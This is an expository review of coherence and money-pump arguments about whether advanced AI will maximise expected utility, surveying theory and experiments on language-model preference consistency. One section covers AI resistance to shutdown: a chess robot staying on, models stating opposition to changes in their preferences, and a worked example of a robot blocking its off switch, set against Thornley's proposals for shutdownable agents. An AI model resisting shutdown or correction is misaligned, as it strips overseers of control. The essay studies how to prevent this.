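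*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) claims only that there is some pressure towards consistency. This pressure can come from the system's own incentive to reform, from the people or selection processes that produce the system, or from competition with more consistent systems. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered. If the program wants both a good membership and a low price, but weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

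Grace expects such changes to be small. A creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red ball is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to develop an exotic new desire.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists roughly what must be true for the pressure to change a system from within. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency, and the realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The system must also treat the loss as a reason to become consistent. It might instead conclude that losing the money was good because every trade along the way was good. Finally, it must be able to change its own preferences.

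Nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Grace notes that people still have Allais preferences after hundreds of thousands of years. She doubts this tells us much about machines, since computers have quickly done things that took people far longer. She also leaves open whether an inconsistent agent should, by its own standards, want to become consistent.

### What immunity is worth

Bales thinks that full immunity to exploitation would probably cost an AI system more than it gained. His evidence includes the company boards that decide by majority vote. Suppose three directors are choosing a site for their company's office:

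| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Cardiff | Leeds | Bristol |
| Bob | Leeds | Bristol | Cardiff |
| Carol | Bristol | Cardiff | Leeds |

Alice, Bob and Carol, the three directors on a board, each have a transitive ranking of Leeds, Bristol and Cardiff as places for the office. But the board's majority preferences form a cycle, because Alice and Bob prefer Leeds to Bristol, Bob and Carol prefer Bristol to Cardiff, and Carol and Alice prefer Cardiff to Leeds. If the office is in Leeds and each move costs £10,000, the board could vote two to one for Cardiff, then for Bristol, then for Leeds again. It would have spent £30,000 to return to Leeds, and all three directors would rather have stayed put.

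Other ways of deciding also have problems. *Collective Dynamic Choice*, by Jackson and Yariv, studies a group choosing a stream of consumption that all its members will share. If the members discount the future differently, every method of combining their utilities is inconsistent over time, unless it lets one member dictate the choice or sometimes picks a stream when another would be better for some members and worse for none.

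Bales infers that boards lose little in practice by being exploitable, or that the benefits of majority voting make up for the losses. A board could also protect itself with a rule against reopening settled questions, which would prevent the vote to return to Leeds. The example therefore suggests that an organisation can avoid losses without having transitive preferences.

Greater intelligence may even make consistency harder. Harris mentions evidence that animals choose more consistently than people do. This may be because an agent that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. Ten options contain 120 sets of three in which preferences could form a circle, while a thousand options contain over 166 million.

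A system also gains nothing from being immune to trades that nobody offers. Suppose a flaw costs a system 3p each time it is triggered, which happens once in every million ordinary transactions. A system that makes ten million transactions a year loses 30p, much less than retraining would cost. But if a trader exploits the flaw a thousand times a day, the system loses £30 a day. So the trades a system is likely to meet depend partly on its own weaknesses. But to exploit a weakness, a trader has to discover it, want to use it, and control the goods involved. If the system has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them.

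Satisfying the axioms wouldn't protect the system from a determined opponent either. People usually take advantage of each other by lying, making threats, or using better information or greater economic power, and all of these work on an expected utility maximiser too. Someone who can't use a money pump might try fraud instead. Immunity to money pumps is therefore less valuable, but it still has some value because some opponents won't have another method.

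### What immunity costs

Developers could spend the same effort on something else. In a system that trades shares, for example, better knowledge of the market might save more money than more consistent preferences would.

Maximising expected utility can also take too much computation. If a system is considering a hundred purchases and the value of each doesn't depend on the others, it can decide on them one at a time. If the value of each depends on which others it makes, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. A shortcut may exist, but not for every utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 result by Camara showing that, for certain simple classes of utility function, a system can find in a reasonable time the choices that rationality requires. For a large class of others it can't, and it must either maximise only approximately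 or satisfy the axioms with choices that aren't even approximately optimal by its original utility function.

Bales doesn't think this rules out a modified exploitation argument. A system can describe the world more coarsely, approximate the best choice, or maximise expected utility only in the situations it is most likely to meet. He suggests that exploitation pushes AI systems towards behaving like expected utility maximisers, especially in common situations and where the danger of exploitation is serious.

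A system that designs its own successor may have a further reason to pass on its preferences unchanged. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor that keeps the first two preferences and has transitive preferences must prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to exchange C for A, which the original system regards as paying to make things worse. Keeping any other two of the preferences would reverse the third in the same way.

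The original system might still accept this if it expected a successor with circular preferences to lose even more. But the successor could avoid those losses by remembering what it had turned down, and the original system could then keep all its preferences. The objection also assumes that the original system cares about what happens regardless of who causes it. If it cared only about its own holdings, its successor's purchases might not matter to it.

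### Inconsistency that optimisation leaves in place

Developers might limit how much computing a system uses, to save money or because they think a system with limited resources is safer. If computing is expensive enough, tolerating an inconsistency is cheaper than removing it. These limits may not last, because the price of computing keeps falling and a developer who ignored the safety concern could gain an advantage over rivals.

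Developers may also want a system to remain inconsistent. If they were unsure which moral theory is right, they might build it to pick one at random for each decision. Its choices would fit no single utility function, but the developers might prefer this to committing it to one theory. The arrangement could be unstable, because a part of the system representing one theory might use its turn to take control permanently, or several parts might agree to merge.

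Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see advantages in systems that are consistent only within a task. An assistant might have complete preferences when writing code and when planning a holiday, but no preference about which of the two its user asks for. If it instead added up its rewards from all tasks, it would have an incentive to steer the user towards requests that are easy to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose preferential gaps between different sequences of tasks, though they say it is unclear how to build these in at scale.

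A system can satisfy its own preferences and still waste its owner's money. Grace imagines an AI system that values red balls at $15 on Tuesdays and less on other days. These preferences are consistent, but if the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the system then buys one for $15, the two together could have done better. That gives the owner a reason to change the system, although the system has no reason to change itself.

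### Finite series and foreseen offers

Limiting the argument to finite series of trades does not weaken it, since every pump so far has been finite. The limit also avoids a problem for the argument, because an infinite series can trap even an expected utility maximiser. In a puzzle published by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in 2004, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one by one. She likes every slice, but if she eats infinitely many, she will be expelled from the garden. One more slice never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so whatever she does about the others, she is better off eating the next. If she follows this reasoning every time, she eats infinitely many slices and is expelled.

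Counting only foreseen trades has a larger effect, because a resolute agent can then avoid the money pumps by planning. Unforeseen trades expose agents with circular preferences to loss more than agents with Allais preferences, so whether we count them affects which axioms the threat of loss supports.

A system with limited computing power may know which offers are coming and still be unable to work out all their consequences. If it will receive twenty offers, and can accept or refuse each one whatever it did before, there are over a million possible sequences of choices.

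### Trades that are common in training

No developer can test a system in every situation, so the pressure is strongest on the choices that training includes. Suppose a system learns to always take an apple over a pear, and a pear over a quince. Utilities of 2 for the apple, 1 for the pear and 0 for the quince fit all its choices.

If training never offers the system a choice between an apple and a quince, its choices there don't determine which it would take. It might take the quince, which would make its preferences circular, and a trader could then exploit it. The circle causes no losses during training, because the pair that completes it never comes up.

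The gap grows quickly with the number of options. Ten kinds of fruit make 45 pairs. Suppose training covers only nine of those pairs, first against second, second against third, and so on down the ranking, and the system follows the ranking in all nine. If it has a strict preference within each of the other 36 pairs, there are 2³⁶ possible combinations of those preferences, or nearly 69 billion, and only one makes the full set of preferences transitive.

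A trained system doesn't form these preferences at random. If it has learned to give each fruit a score, its ranking will be transitive even for pairs it has never seen, and training on a wide enough range of choices might produce a system that maximises expected utility everywhere. But the nine trained choices don't guarantee that it has learned scores. Even if it has, we can't tell from the scores for its training fruit how it will value a mango.

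The same problem arises with gambles. A system trained only on choices between guaranteed outcomes could rank all of those outcomes consistently and still have Allais preferences when it first has to choose between gambles. Consistency in training helps us predict choices like those in training, but to predict other choices we also need to know how the system generalises.

### Trades that people or programs could arrange

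Bales suggests that an AI system might avoid the kinds of exploitation that people can carry out, since it will operate among people. This covers the simple money pumps, because anyone can offer three goods in a circle or a lottery in two stages. It doesn't cover series of trades so long or complicated that only another AI system could find them. Another system with access to the first one's code might find weaknesses that no person would.

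Yudkowsky's argument that a system can fix whatever people can foresee also has a limit, because it can be easier to set a trap than to detect one. Suppose someone multiplies two secret primes, each three hundred digits long. They show the system the product, invite it to bet at even odds on the last digit of the smaller prime, and choose their own side of the bet. They know the answer because they chose the primes, while the system may be unable to factor the product. A cautious system could refuse, but consistent preferences won't protect a system that accepts the bet.

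*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and his co-authors, gives a precise definition of a trader with limited computing power. It describes a market in tickets on mathematical claims. A ticket pays £1 if its claim is true, and its price on a given day serves as the claim's probability. Each trader is a computer program whose time to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A separate process gradually proves more claims.

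A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A gain or loss counts as possible if the proofs so far haven't ruled out the combination of true and false claims that would produce it. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader of this kind can exploit the market. Garrabrant and his co-authors construct an algorithm that satisfies it.

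For example, suppose the market always makes the same mistake as the agent who bet on rain, pricing a ticket on a claim and a ticket on its negation at 60p each. A trader who sells one of each every day gains 20p a day without limit, which the criterion forbids. But if the market makes the mistake for a thousand days and then corrects it for good, the trader's gains stop at £200, which the criterion allows. The market may also price a ticket on the claim that some extremely remote digit of π is a 7 at 10p, provided that no fast program can find a pattern in such digits.

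This gives a clear sense in which a reasoner with limited resources can avoid exploitation without being perfectly consistent at every moment. However, the criterion constrains beliefs, not preferences. The tickets all pay in money, which every trader is assumed to value. A job candidate could satisfy the criterion in his beliefs about mathematics and still pay a corrupt dean for a series of contract swaps that leaves him with the contract he started with.

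Someone could extend the idea by requiring that no fast trader can extract unlimited money from an agent. This would rule out repeating a losing cycle of trades forever. But an agent that repeated the cycle a thousand times and then stopped would meet the requirement, and so would one that kept its circular preferences and learned to refuse the dean. The requirement would limit an agent's total losses without ensuring that it has a utility function.

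### When competition removes the pump

Grace's third route relies on competition to favour consistent systems. Economists have argued similarly that people with exploitable preferences will go bankrupt and cease to matter to the economy. But competition among traders can also protect the people they would like to exploit.

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, imagines someone who values an apple at $10 million because they believe eating it will save their life. In a competitive market, they pay the same price as everyone else. But if they believe only one farm's apples will work, the farmer can charge them far more.

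Laibson then gives a numerical example with a consumer whose preferences change over time. She has 3 units of food for day one, 2 for day two and 1 for day three. The value of each day's food to her is the logarithm of the amount, and each day she gives the future only half weight. On day one she therefore weighs days two and three equally, but on day two she gives day three only half as much weight as day two. She doesn't foresee this change. Her holdings depend on whether she faces one dealer or many:

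| | One dealer | Competing dealers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After the trade on day one | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
| After the trade on day two | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

The single dealer offers trades only just good enough for the consumer to accept. She ends up with less food on every day, and the dealer keeps about a third of a unit. Competing dealers have to offer better terms, and in the example they exchange food on one day for the same amount on another, so she makes two pointless trades but loses nothing. A consumer who foresaw that she would change her mind would be safe even from the single dealer.

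Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove a general version of this result in *Safety in Markets*. In competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with, whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. The theorem covers time-separable preferences, in which the value of consumption on one day doesn't depend on consumption on another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite it for the claim that markets protect preferences that don't fit expected utility, but it doesn't cover all such preferences, and it doesn't show that a market would protect the candidate with circular preferences. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* notes that consumers with changing tastes are generally vulnerable to money pumps, and offers a condition on tastes that can replace time-separability.

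Yariv and Laibson argue in *Safety in Markets* (2004), an earlier version of the paper, that self-defeating series of trades become plausible when transactions are costly, but only if consumers are wrong about their own future behaviour. If each trade in the competitive example above carried a fee, the consumer would end up poorer after moving away from her original holdings and back again.

Markets can therefore weaken the pressure that should make AI systems consistent. A purchasing system with changing preferences might survive among competing sellers because none of them could drain its funds. If it had to deal with a single seller who knew its preferences, it could lose money steadily, and its developer would have a reason to change it. Market prices might not reveal the problem either. *Looking for Evidence of Time-Inconsistent Preferences in Asset Market Data* (Kocherlakota, 2001)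 presents a model in which the prices of resellable assets don't show whether people's preferences are consistent over time.

Avoiding a sure loss of goods doesn't guarantee a good result. In another of Laibson's examples, a consumer starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5) units of food over three days and knows that her preferences will change. If she makes no trade on day one, she will move food from day three to day two once day two arrives. She prefers to eat more on day one instead, and competitive trading takes her to (3, 2, 1). She still has 6 units in total, so she hasn't lost any food overall. But by her preferences on each of the three days, she would have been better off keeping what she had.

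Competition doesn't eliminate hidden charges either. Laibson describes a printer that costs $29.99 and uses about $2,400 of ink over four years, and cites a finding that only 3% of buyers knew the price of ink per page when they bought their printer. A rival firm might gain little by warning them. In his model of bank accounts, customers who learn about the hidden fees stay with the bank because they can avoid the fees and still benefit from its cheap basic account. An AI system that bought printers would need to find out the price of ink, and it could satisfy all four axioms without doing so.

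## Measured preferences of AI systems

A system is exploitable whether its inconsistent preferences cost it a penny a year or its whole budget. To judge whether advanced AI will avoid exploitation, we need to know how much a trader could take and whether that amount falls as systems become more capable. Economists have measured such losses for shoppers, but experiments on language models have mostly measured how often a model's stated preferences conflict.

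### The money pump index

In 2011 the economists Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed a money pump index: the share of a shopper's spending that a trader could take by exploiting inconsistent purchases. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give a simple pair of purchases, restated here with apples and pears:

| | Apple | Pear | Basket bought | Its cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
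|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 2 pears | $5 | $4 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 pear | $5 | $4 |

On Monday a trader who knows the shopper's plans sells the shopper's basket for $5 and buys the other one for $4. On Tuesday she does the same with the baskets reversed. She ends with the fruit she started with and a profit of $2. For a cycle of purchases, with prices pᵢ and basket xᵢ at purchase i, the index is

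Σ pᵢ·(xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁) / Σ pᵢ·xᵢ,

where pᵢ·xᵢ is the cost of the basket and the last purchase leads back to the first. Here it is [(5 − 4) + (5 − 4)] / (5 + 5) = 0.2, so the trader takes a fifth of what the shopper spends.

Economists usually infer that this shopper has circular preferences, because each day the shopper turned down the other basket plus a dollar in change. But a shopper with a preferential gap between the baskets might make the same purchases. The index measures the loss in either case, so it suits a premise about behaviour.

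Echenique and his co-authors recommended taking the mean or median over all the cycles in a record of purchases, but with 25 purchases there are over a trillion possible cycles of length ten. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, avoids listing them all. His method puts the purchases in a random order and selects a small set of cycles, 24² = 576 for 25 purchases, that can be added and subtracted to produce all the others. It repeats this with other random orders and corrects for some cycles turning up more often than others. For 396 households with inconsistent grocery purchases, the method took seconds and gave results close to those from short cycles alone.

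Lanier and colleagues instead measure the total that a trader could extract from the whole record. They prove that this total equals the smallest amount the shopper could have overpaid for the total utility of the purchases, across all well-behaved utility functions. However, the total can be positive even when an ordinary utility function explains the behaviour. Suppose a worker buys one apple at $1 before payday and two apples at $2 each afterwards. The worker spends $5, but could have bought the same baskets in the opposite order for $4, so the total money pump is $1. Yet someone who wants as many apples as each week's budget allows would make the same purchases. For the total to be zero, the shopper must rank baskets consistently and also weigh money against goods in the same way each time.

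Both measures require data on purchases at known prices. A language model's answers about which of two outcomes it prefers can show that its preferences form a cycle, but not how much money the cycle would cost it.

### Fewer circles in larger models

The best-known evidence that preferences become more orderly with scale comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They had each model choose between two outcomes at a time by answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, since some models favour whichever option comes first, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

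They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because the answers varied, they treated the utility of outcome x as a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

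To test Transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated the probability that a model's preferences among them were circular. This probability was below 1% in the largest models. If a model picked a strict preference at random for each pair, it would be 25%, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular.

This supports the Avoidance premise, but a low rate can still leave many circles. Five hundred outcomes contain over 20 million sets of three, and 1% of those is about 207,000. A trader needs only one circle made up of things the trader can supply. But most of the circles may be among outcomes that the model values almost equally, where a trader could charge very little. We can't tell from the rate alone whether they are.

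Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities to lotteries, such as a coin flip between $100 and nothing, and compared each lottery's utility with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in larger models. This was also true when models had to supply the probabilities themselves, for instance when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election with victories by particular candidates. These results are evidence about Independence as well as Transitivity. But the average gap between the two utilities can be small even if a model has Allais preferences, if few of the lotteries involve the choices between certainty and risk that reveal them.

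When models could answer freely, their choices matched the fitted utilities less well. The largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time on questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. This share also grew with scale.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a paper about the gap between models' stated utilities and their behaviour, repeats the fitting procedure with seven newer models and four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, and never less than 88.9%. The figure was 93.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and 95.6% for the larger Qwen3.6-Plus, so a good fit on questions like these doesn't require a particularly capable model.

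### What a forced choice hides

These tests provide much less evidence about Completeness. Mazeika and colleagues used a model's average confidence as a stand-in for it and found that larger models chose more decisively, and more consistently across changes in wording. But a decisive choice can reflect a habit rather than a preference, as with the machine that chooses between an egg and an album by alphabetical order. And an expected utility maximiser that is indifferent between many outcomes would look undecided, even though it has no gaps in its preferences.

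Many models decline to choose when they are allowed to. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of the answers were neutral. The same models would have appeared to rank every pair if they had been forced to choose.

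A neutral answer doesn't prove that a model has a gap, though. "Equal Preference" suggests indifference, and a model might answer "Depends" because the question leaves out facts it needs. To settle the matter, researchers would have to improve one option slightly, as with the dollar added to the egg, and ask again.

Mahajan and colleagues also compared these stated rankings with the models' choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. When they forced a choice in both the questions about values and the dilemmas, the correlation for Meta's Llama-3.1-405B was about 0.2. When they allowed neutral answers about values but still forced a choice in the dilemmas, it rose to about 0.7, because the rankings left out comparisons on which the model had no firm view. When they allowed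 neutral answers in both, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because too few decisive answers remained to build a reliable ranking.

The correlation between capability and agreement also depended on the format. Among the 16 models with a score on a general capability index, it was 0.58 in the mixed format, so more capable models showed better agreement. In the other two formats it was −0.2 and −0.04, neither distinguishable from zero.

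### Whether a better option keeps winning

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, came closer to testing for gaps. They took statements from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, changing only the feature that made the outcome good or bad. People and another model checked these seven-step ladders, and 100 remained. The researchers then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. If a model's preferences are consistent, an improved version should win at least as often as the original against the same alternative.

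Often it didn't. The table gives the share of ladder-and-alternative pairs in which the win rate never fell from one step to the next. It covers three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before answering:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

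Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model did worse than the middle one in both columns. The smallest model with reasoning beat both larger models without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how consistent models are, and that models don't automatically become more consistent as they become more capable.

These results conflict less with the 94% accuracy figure than they seem to. A pair passes only if the win rate holds or rises at all six steps, so even one small dip fails it. If each step independently had a 94% chance of going the right way, only 69% of pairs (0.94⁶) would pass. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the test is strict and add other measures to separate small dips from larger failures.

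The forced choice also makes the failures hard to interpret. Suppose a model chooses A over B, and then B over A+, an improved version of A. Ajayi and colleagues treat these choices as preferences and infer a violation of Transitivity. But if the model has a preferential gap between B and both versions of A, its preferences permit either choice each time. A gap could also explain the decisive answers that count as evidence for Completeness in the other experiment.

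The explanation matters less to a trader than what the model does next. If the model holds A+ and acts on these choices, the single-souring pump works on it unless it remembers that it gave up A+. The experiment used separate questions, so it doesn't show whether a model would use its memory to avoid the pump.

### Tests written for each axiom

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote separate tests for all four axioms. They applied them to small open models, including Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, and compared versions with and without reasoning. The tests work as follows:

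- Completeness: the model compares two options in both orders and may answer "Indifferent". It fails if it calls them incomparable or changes its answer with the order.
- Transitivity: the model compares every pair in a set of three, such as lying to save a life, staying silent and letting someone die, and telling the truth and causing a death. It fails if its answers form a circle.
- Continuity: the model chooses between $20 for certain and a gamble between $30 and $10. The chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and the model should switch to the gamble once and not switch back.
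- Independence: the model chooses between two lotteries, then between the same two mixed with a third. It fails if its preference reverses.

Models that reasoned satisfied the axioms more often, across model families. When Tak and colleagues induced emotions such as fear or anger, through instructions or by altering the model's internal activity, compliance fell modestly, and it fell further with stronger interventions.

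The Continuity test can't detect the violations that matter for the exploitation argument. An agent that would never accept any risk of getting only $10 takes the certain $20 at every step up to a 95% chance of $30, and switches only when $30 becomes certain. It passes the test because it switches exactly once, although it violates Continuity. It would still pass with finer steps, because it would switch only at the end.

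The example Tak and colleagues give for Independence is also easy. It compares a 67% chance of $30 with a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who wants more money prefers the $30 gamble, including people with Allais preferences. In both this test and the Continuity test, Tak and colleagues tell the model in the prompt to maximise its monetary gain, so a model can pass by doing arithmetic with the goal it was given.

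Reasoning models often maximised expected value without being told to. For example, when Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a choice between a certain sum and a gamble, it almost always chose the option worth more on average. This is some evidence that reasoning brings behaviour closer to expected utility maximisation, at least for small gambles with stated probabilities.

The same model nearly always preferred an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls to one with 50 balls in an unknown mixture, when drawing red paid the same prize from both. This looks like the aversion to ambiguity that Elga and Gustafsson's pump exploits, but it could also be a way of breaking ties, because a model that thinks red is equally likely from both urns may choose either. Researchers could test which explanation is right by slightly raising the prize for the unknown urn, and then offering the same bets on black.

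A model may also not treat a hypothetical choice as a real one. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it would rather receive $20 or $30. In its reasoning, it wrote that an AI can't receive money and wrote about what answer the user might expect, then answered "Indifferent". The same model might well choose the $30 if it were managing a budget.

### Prices that invite a trader

The results closest to an actual money pump concern buying and selling. People usually ask more for a mug they own than they would pay for the same mug, a pattern called the endowment effect. Tak and colleagues asked models for the lowest price they would accept for various small items and the highest price they would pay. In every model they tested, the average selling price was lower than the average buying price.

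People tend to ask more for a good than they would pay for it. This makes them miss some trades, but, like the habit of keeping what one has, it protects them from losing money by repeatedly selling and rebuying the same good. The models show the reverse pattern, which exposes them to this loss. If a model would sell a mug for $6 and buy it back for $8, a trader can make $2 each time the model does both. The loss doesn't depend on a long series of trades or a rare good.

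Tak and colleagues suspected that selling prices were low because a model might take selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted, so they told Qwen3-4B that the item was a gift and that someone else had asked to buy it. The selling price rose but stayed below the buying price. They suggest that models trained to be helpful may name a price that is fair to the other party rather than one that benefits themselves.

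The models made no real trades. They answered questions about buying and selling separately, and a model given both prices in a single conversation might detect the problem. Still, the finding counts against Avoidance for these models if their makers let them trade on such prices. A simple remedy would be to program a purchasing system never to sell an item for less than it would pay to replace it.

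A system can also waste money by misjudging what its user wants. Some programs ask a language model how much a person would pay for things and then choose on that person's behalf. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, 2026) examined whether one utility function could reproduce such judgments. If it could, the difference between the prices for two items would equal the payment that makes the person indifferent to swapping one for the other. They conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the judgments.

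Suppose a model estimates that its user would pay $30 for a lamp, $20 for a clock, and $15 to exchange the clock for the lamp. The user owns the clock. An assistant that traded at these prices would pay $15 for the exchange, sell the lamp for $30 and buy the clock back for $20, leaving the user with the same clock and $5 less. The user would lose this money even if the model had no preferences of its own about lamps or clocks, because the inconsistency is in its estimates of what the user would pay.

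### A gap between early and late shutdown

The experiments so far have looked for unplanned gaps and inconsistencies in AI systems' preferences. Thornley wants developers to create one kind of gap deliberately, so that the systems don't resist being switched off.

Omohundro's chess robot would resist shutdown because it could win more games by staying on. Mazeika and colleagues found a related tendency in models' stated preferences. When presented with futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed, larger models were more opposed to reversals of their stronger preferences. This doesn't show that the models would act to prevent such changes, but it gives developers a reason to consider what would happen if they did.

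In Thornley's proposal, a trajectory is everything that happens from when an agent starts until its shutdown. The agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Suppose a robot picks apples and its owner may switch it off at noon or at six. It prefers 50 apples by noon to 40, and 100 apples by six to 90. But it has no preference between 40 apples with shutdown at noon and 100 apples with shutdown at six, and this gap remains if someone adds a few apples to either.

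Now suppose the robot can block its off switch, which takes as long as picking five apples:

| | Chance of shutdown at noon | Apples if shut down at noon | Apples if shut down at six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 90% | 40 | 100 |
| Block the switch | 10% | 35 | 95 |

A robot that maximised the expected number of apples would block the switch, because blocking it raises the average from 46 apples to 89. The gap alone doesn't prevent the robot from blocking the switch, because it permits either choice.

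Thornley therefore adds a requirement called Timestep Dominance. The agent must not choose an option if another gives it at least as much expected utility for every possible shutdown time, and more for at least one. The robot would lose five apples by blocking the switch, whether shutdown comes at noon or at six, so it leaves the switch alone. It would do this no matter how much blocking changed the chance of an early shutdown, because the requirement does not depend on that chance.

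This combination doesn't fit the model in which every utility function in a set must agree. Suppose a coin toss comes first. On heads the robot faces the choice above, and on tails it is certain to be shut down at noon with 200 apples. If it plans to leave the switch alone on heads, it averages about 124 apples in the cases where shutdown comes at noon. If it plans to block the switch, most of the poor mornings no longer end in a noon shutdown, so that average rises to 185. Blocking still gives it fewer apples at six, 95 against 100. Neither plan therefore dominates before the toss, but after heads the robot must leave the switch alone. Independence would require the same preference before and after the toss.

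Gustafsson has no money pump against a robot that merely lacks a preference before the toss, but Thornley's later theory allows the robot's preference to reverse after it. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he argues that an agent with the right gaps in its preferences, and some further properties, will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for each length of time. Suppose the robot gives noon and six equal weight. Before the toss, the plan to block the switch scores (185 + 95) / 2 = 140, and the plan to leave it alone scores about 112. If the coin lands heads, blocking then scores 65 and leaving it alone scores 70. If the robot could bind itself before the toss, it would give up a few apples to guarantee that it blocks the switch. A developer would therefore want it to choose after the toss, with no way to commit itself earlier.

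*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024) was a first step towards finding out whether developers can train such gaps. Thornley and his co-authors trained simple agents to collect coins in gridworlds, which are small simulated mazes of squares. An agent could press a button to delay its shutdown and collect coins for longer. The researchers wanted agents to choose at random between shorter and longer runs, but to collect coins effectively in whichever they chose.

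The agent's reward had two parts. The first was a score for the coins it collected, as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length, so adding coins that only a longer run could reach didn't make longer runs more rewarding. The second was a discount that shrank the reward each time the agent repeated a length it had already chosen in the same series of runs. In a simplified version where each repetition multiplies the reward by 0.9, an agent that collects everything it can earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439 over four long runs, but 1 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.9 = 3.8 over two long and two short ones. Since the agent can't remember its earlier runs, it does well to choose a length at random each time.

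The agents learned to collect most of the available coins and to choose between lengths nearly at random, while agents trained on an ordinary coin reward settled on one length.

This shows that training can produce the intended pattern of choice in a very simple setting. It doesn't test the Avoidance premise, because no trader tried to exploit the agents and the reward penalised them for acting as if they preferred one length. But it counts against the idea that training must remove such gaps, since the reward here created one and maintained it. More capable agents could still behave differently, particularly if they planned several runs together. Wentworth's worry about trammelling concerns that kind of planning, so it can't be tested on agents that can't remember their last run.

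## Redescribing outcomes so that the axioms hold

Money pumps and experiments on preferences both start from a list of outcomes that a philosopher or researcher has drawn up. An agent that seems to violate an axiom on one list may satisfy it on another. This gives defenders of the exploitation argument an easy repair, because they can describe an agent's outcomes in more detail until the violation disappears. But the repair threatens Informativeness, the premise that knowing an AI system acts as if it maximised expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

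### A circle of trades that maximises utility

In an example from Bales, an agent starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, pays another to swap the banana for a carrot, and pays a third to get an apple again. It looks like a victim of the three-penny pump. But suppose that a banana at time 1 and a banana at time 2 are different outcomes, and that the agent has these utilities:

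| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Banana | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrot | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose losing a penny lowers the agent's utility by 1, and the agent adds up its utilities over the three times. Making all three trades gives a total of 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 3. Stopping after two trades gives 2, stopping after one gives 1, and keeping the apple throughout gives 2. The agent therefore maximises utility by making all three trades. A shopkeeper who wanted something different in the window each day might have preferences like these, and wouldn't think the pennies wasted.

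The same method works for any behaviour. We can assign a utility of 1 to every complete history in which the agent acts as it would in fact act, and 0 to every other history. The agent's actual behaviour then has an expected utility of 1, and any other behaviour would have less. The utilities must be assigned to complete histories. If a robot programmed to switch itself off after ten steps instead got a point for each step at which it followed its program, it might get more points by staying on.

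Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this kind of construction in 2018 to argue that money-pump arguments don't show that an AI system will pursue goals. Grace, who disagrees with his conclusion, gives the example of a creature that just twitches. Its twitching maximises a utility function that ranks those exact twitches above everything else. AI Impacts notes that any history of behaviour we might observe maximises some utility function in the same way.

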